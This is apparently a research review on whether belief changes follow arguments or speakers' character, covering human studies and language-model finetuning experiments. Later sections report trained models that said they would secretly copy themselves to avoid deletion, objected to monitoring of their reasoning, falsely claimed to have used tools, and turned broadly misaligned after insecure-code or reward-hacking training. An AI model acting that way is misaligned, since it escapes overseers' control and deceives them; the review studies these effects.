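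Replacing Crick with another author seems to make little difference to how much people's belief in free will changes. His passage lowered it by 0.17 standard deviations and other texts lowered it by 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Genschow and colleagues also compared the experiments by format and by how actively people engaged with the material. People who had to summarise or rewrite the material straight away changed their beliefs most. Genschow and colleagues did not compare the experiments by the author's tone.

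### Punishment and blame

Azim Shariff and colleagues (2014) ran four studies on belief in free will and attitudes to punishment. In the first, a survey, people with weaker belief in free will were less attached to retribution but no less willing to punish for the sake of good effects such as deterrence, which is the pattern that the argument from determinism supports. A survey can't show that the belief caused the attitude, so in the later studies they tried to change the belief. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Minimizing Belief in Free Will May Lessen Support for Criminal Punishment*, students read either a passage rejecting free will or an unrelated one, and then a story about a man who had beaten another man to death. Those who had read the passage rejecting free will sentenced him to about 5 years in prison, and the others to about 10.

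Crick was the speaker here as well, according to Genschow and colleagues, so this experiment has the same confound. In the next experiment, students read a neuroscience article that only implied a mechanical view of human behaviour, without rejecting free will outright. They still blamed the killer less and gave shorter sentences than students who read about nuclear power or headache remedies. The drop in blame statistically accounted for the drop in sentences. If this result is sound, it is better evidence for argument-following than anything in the cheating studies, because the readers had to draw the conclusion themselves and had no debunker to copy.

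The last study followed students through a term. Those who took a course in cognitive neuroscience recommended a lighter sentence at the end than at the beginning, while geography students' recommendations did not change. But the students had chosen their own courses, and the lecturer and classmates may have influenced the neuroscience students as well as the facts they learned about the brain.

These findings have not held up much better than the ones on cheating. Genschow and colleagues found nine experiments on punishment. On average, doubts about free will reduced punishment by 0.15 standard deviations, but the confidence interval (−0.36 to 0.07) includes zero, and correcting for small studies again removed the effect. The average effect is in the direction expected from the argument, but its size is uncertain and may be zero.

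Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, conclude that people's opinion about free will in general has little effect on their moral judgements, because they judge whether the particular wrongdoer could choose. The first study had participants read statements meant to threaten belief in free will, and found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. The second tried six ways of threatening that belief, and none changed how much people blamed a wrongdoer or how wrong they thought his act. The third also varied how much capacity to choose the wrongdoer seemed to have, which strongly affected people's judgements. A fourth, using stories about agents with more or less apparent free will, confirmed that perceived capacity to choose was what linked free will to blame.

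People who went on blaming may have been reasoning correctly from their own premises. Determinism gives a compatibilist no reason to stop blaming, and Genschow and colleagues note that compatibilism is more common among the general public than philosophers and psychologists used to assume. A compatibilist should still want to know whether the wrongdoer could respond to reasons, which is roughly what participants in the third study paid attention to. The experiments would have been more informative if researchers had first asked each participant whether determinism and desert are compatible, and then looked for an effect only among those who said no.

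### Doubting moral truth

Psychologists have done much less work on whether doubts about moral truth change behaviour. In *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2013), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin report an experiment in which a street canvasser collected money for poor children. Before requesting a donation, the canvasser asked some passers-by whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong. The canvasser asked others a question suggesting that morals come from culture and have no absolutely right answers, and asked a control group neither question. People who heard the first question were about twice as likely to give as people in either other group. In a second experiment, people online said how much they would give, and those reminded of moral facts again said they would give more than the others did.

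In this study's street experiment, suggesting that there are moral facts changed people's behaviour, but a question that cast doubt on moral truth left donations at about the same level as in the control group. The study therefore doesn't show that doubting moral truth makes people selfish, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. The effect of the argument is again hard to separate from the effect of the speaker, because the same person asked the question and collected the donations. People may find it embarrassing to refuse a canvasser who opens by asking whether some things are simply wrong.

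Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak (2013) reported a more worrying result in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*. In their first experiment, people who read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation in other cultures cheated more in a raffle than people who read an argument that the practice is wrong everywhere. In the second, people who read a relativist definition of morality were more willing to commit petty theft than people who read an absolutist one.

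Relativists usually think that moral claims can be true relative to a culture, so relativism is not nihilism. Since most cultures forbid stealing, it is hard to see how relativism would give an American student a reason to steal. The result therefore seems to reflect a stereotype of relativists, or else another case of people drawing a bad inference. The first experiment also applied the argument to the mutilation of girls, so readers may have responded to an imagined author willing to tolerate that, and not to the metaethics. This is less of a worry for the second experiment, because the definition it used reveals very little about who wrote it. Neither study appears to have been replicated on anything like the scale of those on free will, and both come from the same period and style of research as the cheating result, so it would be unwise to rely on them heavily.

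### Reputation and conduct

If certain beliefs tend to go with a certain character, we might expect people who doubt free will to have a worse character than people who don't. Damien Crone and Neil Levy tested this in four studies with 921 people. Why Evolution Is True's *New study* (2018) describes the method. The researchers asked people about their existing beliefs about free will rather than trying to change them. They then gave people money to divide between themselves and charities, and had them roll dice in private and report the results, with higher payments for some numbers. Belief in free will predicted neither generosity nor honesty. How much people saw themselves as having traits such as compassion and fairness did predict both in three of the four studies, so the tests could detect some relationships.

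In the Neuroscience News article *Belief in Free Will Unrelated to Moral Behavior*, Crone says belief in free will is "probably a long way down the list" of things that predict moral behaviour. He and Levy stress that they can't rule out a link in particular circumstances, but in a post for the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, they call worries about losing the illusion of free will overblown.

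Some correlations between belief in free will and moral behavior remain. Earlier experiments by Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2009) linked disbelief in free will to aggression and unhelpfulness. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2023 study in which belief in free will was correlated with willingness to help. According to that study's title, however, belief in dualism is the best predictor of helping. People who believe in souls often believe in free will too, so the helpfulness may be linked to their belief in souls rather than their belief in free will.

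Crone and Levy's result suggests that determinists don't deserve their bad reputation. That reputation can still be common in what others write about them, and a language model learns from that writing.

Research on atheists shows how strong such a reputation can be. Will Gervais and colleagues (2017) told more than 3,000 people in 13 countries about a man who tortured animals as a boy and grew up to murder homeless people. They asked some participants whether he was more likely to be a teacher or a teacher who doesn't believe in any gods. For others, the second option was a teacher who is a religious believer. The second option can't be more likely, because it describes only some teachers, but people tend to choose it when the extra detail seems to fit. Participants chose it about twice as often when it described an atheist, and even atheists showed this bias. Gervais and two colleagues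 had found something similar in 2011 with a man who had only damaged a parked car and driven off.

The finding that people stereotype atheists as immoral has therefore held up much better than the claim that doubting free will makes people immoral. Most atheists aren't moral nihilists, but the idea that everything is permitted without God treats them as if they were. People probably think at least as badly of actual nihilists, who, unlike most atheists, deny that murder is wrong.

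### The same message from someone else

None of the free will experiments gave people the same claims from different speakers. Psychologists who study persuasion have done this for decades, usually with politics. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a proposal for either a generous welfare programme or a harsh one. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen also told them which party supported the proposal, its contents hardly mattered, and liberals would support the harsh programme if they thought Democrats did. The students still believed they had based their views on the policy itself, which is another reason not to rely on what people, or models, say about why they changed their views.

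Later experiments found that the message matters more than earlier ones had suggested. John Bullock (2011) gave people fuller descriptions of policies and found that the content affected their opinions at least as much as the party label did. Across 24 policy issues, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) paired arguments for one side with the news that the participant's favoured leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other. The leader's position changed people's minds, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not the leader disagreed with them. People seem to have treated the argument and the leader's opinion as separate pieces of information and added them up. If that holds more widely, it may be better for researchers to ask how much the argument and the speaker each contribute than to ask which one matters.

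We can learn only so much from these studies about a cold reply to someone with a tiresome uncle, because people's responses to party labels show how far they trust a source, not whether they take on its other traits. Trump's endorsement can persuade a voter to support a tariff without making her talk like him.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied speakers who argue against the position people expect them to take. Their participants read a speech criticising a company for polluting a river. Some were told that the speaker had a background in business or was addressing supporters of business, and others that his background or audience was environmentalist. The speech changed more minds when participants would have expected the speaker to defend the company. They apparently reasoned that the facts had probably led him to criticise it, since neither his sympathies nor his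 audience explained what he said.

By the same reasoning, a gentle hospice nurse might argue for nihilism more convincingly than a sneering speaker would, since she has less obvious motive for wanting morality to be false. An atypical speaker in a training document could then strengthen the model's belief as well as change the character it learns with that belief.

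## Does a belief implanted in a language model reach its moral judgements?

A belief implanted in a language model can affect its moral judgements when a question is plainly about that belief, but often doesn't when the connection is less obvious. This matters to the developer with the cold model, because argument-following requires the model to hold the belief and reason from it. If her model only recites nihilism when asked about it, nihilism can't be its reason for telling a user to stop visiting her uncle. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that implanted false facts about things like cakes and planets. No published experiment appears to have implanted determinism, moral realism or nihilism in a model and then measured its moral judgements, so we have to infer their effects.

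### How to tell whether a model believes something

Slocum and colleagues call an implanted belief deep if it behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. The model should use the belief in related tasks, keep it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents its other beliefs. The team tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by implanting 24 false facts one at a time.

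The facts had four levels of plausibility. The most plausible were invented events from after the model's training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. False but conceivable versions of earlier events ranked second, and technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, ranked third. The least plausible were "egregious" falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

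Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a fact by asking questions that didn't mention it. They might ask the model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F to write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. SDF did well on these tests except with some egregious facts. But the judge skipped ambiguous answers, so a high score doesn't show how often the fact affected an answer.

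The researchers challenged the beliefs by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue with it over four turns. Most SDF beliefs survived, and the model's replies sometimes defended them with details from the invented world. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

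Other methods did worse. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt, the model used it readily but often gave it up when challenged. Mechanistic editing, which directly changes the internal numbers that link, say, cakes to an oven temperature, often implanted only one aspect of a claim.

Even SDF sometimes produced a belief that appeared in some contexts but not others. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A model trained on nihilist essays might likewise deny that anyone has duties when writing about ethics, but readily identify the mistake when a user asks what is wrong with one of those essays. We should be careful about saying that such a model believes nihilism, or that its advice follows from nihilism.

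The internal test used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classed the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every invented event set after the training data ends and three of the five set before. The probes may have responded to something other than disbelief, such as the slightly odd wording of synthetic documents.

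Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a different internal test. They translated activations from the middle of the model into words and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. A model trained by SDF on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, but not the one it had learned. This test would be awkward to use on nihilism, because any discussion of ethics is likely to include the word "wrong".

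### Varied documents and indirect questions

The question about the uncle is indirect because it doesn't mention metaethics. Slocum and colleagues found that how much an implanted belief affects answers to indirect questions depends heavily on how varied the training documents are. They kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. When every document paraphrased the same description of the false world, the model did about as well as any other on direct questions about the implanted fact, but much worse on questions that required reasoning from it. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect.

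The developer's nihilist essays resemble the paraphrases because they all argue for the same thesis in the same kind of document. If nihilism behaves like the facts in these experiments, her model should profess it when asked and otherwise advise people much as before. Instead, the model became colder about uncles, which is a small reason to suspect that it learned something besides the thesis. Her several thousand essays may also be barely enough to implant the belief, since implanted facts typically took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

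Adding variety to the training data would help the belief spread, but would also make it harder to keep cold advice out. For example, newspapers from a nihilist world would include an advice column, where the columnist might have to tell a reader whether to visit an uncle. The tests on facts have a similar weakness, since their documents also spelled out some of the consequences.

Before training, the developer could estimate how hard nihilism would be to implant. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how deeply SDF implanted them (r² near 0.6). Asking the model directly how plausible it found each fact was much less informative.

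### Teaching a model that some AIs are persons

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model came to treat some AI systems as moral persons, applied these methods to a claim with moral content. The experimenter invented a research body, the Machine Cognition Consortium. In the false world, it assesses fourteen AI systems in 2027 and finds that eleven are moral persons. These eleven are "long-horizon" systems, which keep their memories and work on projects over long periods. The experimenter generated 6,903 documents about this, from technology journalism to patent claims, and trained Qwen3-32B on them three times over.

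The model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief. The scores came from comparing its answers with a second invented world, in which the Consortium had reached the opposite conclusion. An untrained copy also tended to score highly when the experimenter put the description in its prompt.

The experimenter then told the models about a scandal in which an AI system took money from its user's bitcoin wallet and said it deserved the money because it had to write clickbait without pay. The experimenter asked them ten questions about this, such as who was responsible, in five versions each. The untrained model almost never sided with the AI. The trained model did in 38% of its answers, and the untrained model with the description in its prompt did much more often than that.

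The larger effect of prompting suggests that the model could draw the moral conclusion but, after training, often failed to recall the belief. In one conversation, a user asked the trained model whether it was OK to permanently delete a language model he found annoying, and it answered that he was generally free to. When he added that the language model was a long-horizon agent, the trained model cited the Consortium's assessment and reasoned that deleting an agent that met the criteria could be like ending a person's life.

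The model applied a general claim to a new case and changed its judgement accordingly, which looks a good deal like following an argument. But it had less to infer than it seems, because the description behind the documents already stated that these systems' interests create genuine claims on the people who deploy them.

The experimenter also had another AI model act as an auditor and hold conversations of up to 30 turns with the trained and untrained models, in seven scenarios run five times each. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the Consortium's assessment didn't include it. In one run it said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion. But it did not judge it legitimate for an AI to disable its own shutdown.

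In five other scenarios, the trained model behaved much like the untrained one, even though most of them involved a conflict between human and AI interests. In one, the model had to delete an AI that had said it wanted to go on existing. In another, it could make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained of degrading, unpaid work. The trained model did badly in the remaining scenario, where most of its bad scores came from repeatedly claiming to have used software tools when it had not.

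These results are only suggestive. Five runs per scenario can reveal a large difference but not a moderate one, and some of the untrained model's runs failed. The judge marked the trained model down for making up the Consortium, though training had taught the model that the Consortium existed. The experimenter didn't train a second model on documents in which the Consortium denied that AI systems were persons, so some of the shift may have come from training on thousands of documents about AI, whatever their position on personhood.

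The experimenter also did not vary the voice of the documents. They reported the findings of a prestigious institution, so the model is unlikely to have learned to sound like a rebellious AI from them. But its pretraining data presumably included many rebellious AIs, and an AI that declares itself a person and plans its escape is a familiar character in fiction. The model could also have reasoned that a person facing deletion might be justified in escaping. The interview fits both explanations, as does the reply about the uncle.

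### How far a false fact spreads

Another experiment used probes to check whether training a model on a false fact changes its related beliefs. The experimenter trained two small Llama models on one egregious falsehood at a time. One set of documents gave bad instructions for baking cakes, another reported the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and a third claimed that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

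For each falsehood, the experimenter collected 20 statements that it made more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated statements. If astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools have probably updated their science curricula. The probe estimated how true the model took each statement to be, using

ŷ = σ(wᵀa), where w = μ_T − μ_F

Here a is the model's activation on the statement, and μ_T and μ_F are its average activations on known truths and known falsehoods. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A statement scores highly if its activation lies in the direction from typical falsehoods to typical truths. The table shows how much the average scores changed after training. The models had 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

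| Falsehood | Model | Falsehood itself | Likely consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

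In the smaller model, all three falsehoods made their likely consequences seem more true, but scores on unrelated statements also changed, so not all of the effect was inference. In the larger model, scores on unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but only the falsehood about mathematics clearly affected its consequences. The larger model learned the falsehood about baking, but scores on that falsehood's consequences were not affected.

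The claim about mathematics is also the most like a metaphysical thesis, because it is general and affects what we should think about many other statements. Perhaps general claims spread further than particular ones. But this is only one falsehood in a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and the experiment used only 20 statements of each kind.

Training on falsehoods also weakened the distinction between truth and falsehood in general. In the larger model, the gap between average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The experimenter attributes the drop to the falsehoods, but training on a set of mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may have the same effect. A model that has become less confident about everything may also become less confident that people have duties, without inferring this from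 nihilism.

### Stating a belief and reading about it

Implanted beliefs about morally charged subjects also seem to have limited reach. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. The researchers also trained models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The effects weakened as questions became less political, but extended to a practical task that measured gender bias.

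Training a model to state beliefs as its own can affect its behaviour quite strongly. 1a3orn (2025), in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, trained a small model from Mistral to answer questions as a Catholic. The training data contained no refusals on moral grounds, but a tenth of it was refusals for other reasons, such as a question being gibberish. The trained model refused about 80% of 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion, and only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to it. When the non-moral refusals were left out of the training data, the refusal rate for the conflicting requests fell to about 17%.

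The model could have been repeating how Catholics respond to such requests in its pretraining text, which must contain many examples. So 1a3orn invented a religion called Gramenism, which worships grass and forbids monoculture, including lawns of a single species and bread made from a single grain. After training on questions and answers about Gramenist doctrine, the model refused about 60% of requests that conflicted with that doctrine, including one for help planting a monoculture lawn.

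This is fairly good evidence that a model can act on a doctrine, because Gramenists have no reputation for it to imitate. But the training answers came from a believer, so the model learned a character along with the doctrine. The character alone could explain some of its refusals, since any devout person might decline to list reasons why her religion is dumb. Refusing to help with the lawn requires some grasp of the doctrine, which the model did not always have. When a user asked for a single-grain bread recipe, it supplied one and explained that the bread honoured the divine unity of one grain.

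Training a model to profess a belief seems to affect its conduct more than training it on documents about the belief. Speaker-following would explain this, since professing a belief gives the model a role to play, while documents only give it information. Another explanation may be that training conversations resemble the conversations used to test the model more closely than documents do. We can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right, because none of them changed only the speaker while keeping the format the same.

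Researchers could also change the moral judgement directly, without implanting a belief. *CounterMoral* (2026) is a benchmark for edits that attach a new verdict to an action, much as earlier work edited models to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such an edit might well make a model say that nobody has a duty to visit an uncle. But we would learn nothing from it about how nihilism affects a model, because the model needn't have any belief from which the verdict follows.

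### Is nihilism like a fact about cakes?

Nihilism differs from these facts in ways that make it easier to implant and harder to test. The information about cakes in books and on websites is mostly consistent, but the same sources contain arguments for and against moral facts, with no agreed answer. A model's training data probably includes Mackie and his critics. Nihilism should therefore be less like the inverse cube law and more like a claim that the model already treats as conceivable. The model has probably also learned the standard objections, so a long debate might weaken this belief more than it would weaken belief in a false story about a golfer.

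A larger problem is that a world without moral facts looks just like a world with them. If cakes baked at 450°F, recipes and ovens would be different, and synthetic documents could describe the difference. If nihilism is true, people still argue about right and wrong, and the documents can only state that they are mistaken. Experimenters usually make such a claim concrete by inventing an authority, as in the experiment on moral persons. The model may then learn only that experts accept nihilism, which it could believe without being a nihilist. The model that learned about the Consortium did endorse its conclusion, so the two beliefs may often occur together, but an experimenter would have to check.

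The tests of depth are hard to apply for the same reason. It is hard to think of an estimate, like the bakery's maintenance budget, that should change if there are no moral facts. Determinism has the same problem, because compatibilists expect a deterministic world to contain the same choices, courts and apologies as any other. The tests would have to use moral questions instead, and the right answers to those depend on further premises. As Joyce and Olson would point out, a sincere error theorist can go on condemning lies. So if a model professes nihilism and still gives warm advice, its belief may be shallow, or it may be reasoning correctly, since nihilism gives no reason to be cold.

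Probes may be unreliable here as well. Researchers train them on undisputed statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applies several such classifiers to a contested claim, by checking whether models that deny being sentient represent those denials as true, and concludes that the models aren't lying. The method can therefore be tried on a metaphysical question, but we don't know what a probe detects when the question has no settled answer. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes partly tracked how "normal" a statement was, including how culturally conservative it was. A probe like that might classify nihilism as false because the claim is shocking.

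### Models that claim to be conscious

The experiments closest to implanting a metaphysical belief concern consciousness. Free will has been studied less in this way. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), for example, examines whether language models themselves have free will, but doesn't train a model to believe anything about it. Sutradhar and Roger generated a bank of about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from linguistics to video games, but philosophy isn't one of them.

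In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is conscious and has feelings. They then tested it on 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data. The model now said that AI systems deserve moral consideration. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When a user invited it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses protecting the privacy of AI systems' thoughts. It remained helpful, and the researchers did not see it undermine any task.

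Much of this could come from the model following an argument. Many people think a conscious being has interests, that its interests count morally, and that shutting it down may therefore harm it. A model that accepted those premises and then came to believe it was conscious should reach roughly the conclusions GPT-4.1 did. One reader of the researchers' post made this point, calling most of the new preferences obvious consequences of the model's belief that it was conscious.

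The researchers also consider whether the model had learned to play the role of a conscious AI. The training answers were in the first person, so the model learned the claim together with the character, and the researchers never had another speaker make the claim. They trained another model to say that it was a conscious human, and it behaved somewhat differently, so the first model's new preferences were probably not just those of people in general. The first model also showed no clear new wish for a physical body. Telling GPT-4.1 without this training to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences in the same directions as training did, but much more strongly. We would expect this if training had taught the model a role, but a model playing a conscious AI could also be working out what such an AI would have reason to want.

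The strength of the effect also depended on the model. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same directions but less. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports further differences between models trained on text that emphasised autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation without directly claiming consciousness. Behaviours that might all seem cooperative, such as committing to an answer and staying accurate when the user disagrees, did not change together across the models. If the same training affects each model differently, we couldn't infer much about other models from an experiment on nihilism in a single one.

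GPT-4.1 also expressed empathy towards humans more often, which is hard to explain as a conclusion from its new belief. Learning that it is conscious gives an AI a reason to think that its own feelings matter, but no new reason to think that people's feelings do. The extra empathy looks more like a trait of the character the model had learned to play.

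## Why might a model take on the believer's character along with the belief?

A model might take on a believer's character because inferring who wrote a text helps it predict what comes next. If a model has learned that people who defend nihilism tend to be callous, then training it on nihilist essays may make it write more callously, on everyday subjects such as family as well as on ethics. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where changing only what the training data shows about its author can change how the model behaves. But most of that evidence comes from models trained on answers to users, and the effect may be weaker when a model learns from documents.

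### Guessing the author

We can write the hypothesis as a formula:

P(trait | D) = Σₐ P(trait | a) × P(a | D)

D is the set of training documents, and *a* is a type of author, such as callous or kind. P(trait | a) is the probability that an author of that type has the trait, and P(a | D) is the probability that an author of that type wrote the documents. The formula averages P(trait | a) over the types, giving more weight to types more likely to have written D. The hypothesis is that finetuning on D changes these weights, and that the model then writes like the types of author whose weights increased.

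Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of nihilist authors are callous and the rest are kind. A callous author writes a kindly document with probability 0.1, and a kind author does so with probability 0.9. The model then trains on one kindly defence of nihilism. The probability that a nihilist author is callous and writes a kindly document is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that the author is kind and writes one is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that this document's author is callous is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

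Suppose also that a callous author would tell the user to stop visiting her uncle nine times in ten, and a kind author only once in ten. The formula gives a 74% chance of this advice before the kindly document (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and about 35% after it. The document defends the same thesis as any other nihilist essay, so the difference can't come from the argument.

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to the Assistant, the character that answers users. On their account, pretraining leaves a model with a distribution over characters that the Assistant might turn out to be. Each training example then raises the weight of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. Because the model still has a distribution after this training, what a user says can bring out different characters. *R²A* (2026) gives a similar formula, an integral that combines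 the probability that the model selects each persona with the probability that the persona behaves in a certain way. It presents this as a description of the model's overall behavior, without assuming that the model has separate parts for selecting a persona and producing its behavior.

This account doesn't directly cover the nihilist essays. When Marks and colleagues discuss training examples, they mostly mean the Assistant's own answers, which are evidence about the Assistant, but somebody else wrote the essays. A model could learn that their author is callous and still answer users exactly as before, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

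Documents that describe the Assistant can affect how it behaves. Marks and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. But the nihilist essays don't mention any AI assistant. If the essays make the model's advice colder, the model must have connected their author to the Assistant in some other way.

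### One writer, thousands of essays

If the developer trains her model on another kindly essay by the same author, the probability that the author is callous falls from 31% to about 5%, and one more essay takes it below 1%. This calculation treats every essay as independent evidence, as if a callous author were equally unlikely to write kindly each time. On that assumption, a few thousand essays by hospice nurses would be far more than enough to rule out callousness. The assumption fails for a language model instructed to write tenderly, because it will do so in every essay.

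Suppose instead that each author either always writes kindly or never does, and that one in ten callous authors and nine in ten kind authors always do. The first kindly essay still lowers the probability that its author is callous to 31%, but the next thousand by the same author don't change it. Similarly, a hundred glowing reviews of a restaurant are little better evidence than one if the owner's brother wrote them all.

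Synthetic essays usually share more than their tone. If one model writes them all from the same description of the world, they are likely to share favourite phrases and ways of building an argument. Models can detect at least some signatures of this kind. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers asked a model whether it had written various texts. When it had, it claimed authorship with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model implicitly compares the hypothesis that it wrote the text with the hypothesis that someone else did. A model that can do this might also detect that one writer produced the training documents attributed to a nurse, a pastor and an encyclopaedist, though the experiment didn't test that.

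The number of writers matters because the essays are evidence about both who wrote them and what nihilists are generally like. If a thousand kind nihilists each wrote one essay, the collection would show that kindness is fairly common among nihilists. If one kind nihilist wrote them all, it would show only that one such person exists, and if a machine wrote them to order, it wouldn't show even that. So a model could learn to write very gentle nihilist essays while still portraying nihilists in general as callous. Using different bylines and many different prompts would probably help, but the developer would still have far fewer independent sources than documents.

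### The same code for a security course

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of the hypothesis because insecure code contains no argument for harming people, so a model that becomes malicious after training on it can't have been following one. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers then made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

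As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests to say it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as the formula predicts if kind and malicious programmers are about equally likely to write vulnerable code for a teacher. Developers now use this technique deliberately and call it inoculation prompting.

We could explain away a nihilist essay in the same way. If a philosophy tutor asked students to "Defend moral nihilism", an essay doing so is weak evidence that its author is callous, because a kind student would have written much the same thing.

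Other experiments fit the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names may well be writing in a century when there were 38 states, even though the names themselves don't imply anything about the number of states.

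The way training data is bad also seems to matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Some of the advice was cartoonishly wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and some was wrong in subtle, technical ways. Both kinds made the model broadly misaligned, but models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more satirical and absurd answers to unrelated questions, while those trained on the subtle advice were less likely to recommend crimes. This is roughly what we'd expect if the models were picking up the character of the advice's likely author, since a joker would write the cartoonish advice and a convincing fraud would write the subtle kind.

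Nadaf compares this explanation with a less interesting one, which he calls accumulation. Finetuning adjusts whatever parts of the model help with the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour too. On this view, a model can become broadly misaligned without inferring anything about an author.

To test the two accounts, he measured how much the first training update to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code would raise it about 7% more than the same code with an educational framing. The code was identical, so only its apparent purpose can explain the difference. But an ordinary, harmless chat dataset would raise the probability more than either. Most of the initial effect therefore had nothing to do with anyone's intentions, as we would expect from the accumulation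 account.

The original control also failed on this model when Nadaf judged its actual answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. So a framing that prevents misalignment in one model by making the author seem harmless may not do so in another, especially a smaller one.

### Characters inside the model

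If finetuning works by changing which character a model expresses, we should be able to find that character in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the features whose activation had increased most, a technique called steering.

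Researchers picked out the ten features, from 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

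Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many characters, some of them nasty. When a developer then trains it on bad advice, strengthening a nasty character makes all the bad answers more probable at once, which training rewards. But that character also has views about money, power and other people, so the model takes on those views too. On this account, training changes the model as if it had calculated probabilities about authors, though the model needn't actually calculate them.

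The researchers also produced misalignment without showing the model any bad text. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model, write its own answers, and used another model to reward the incorrect ones. The trained model became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on a self-described "bad boy" persona. Scores contain very little information about anyone's character, so most of the persona's detail must already have been in the model.

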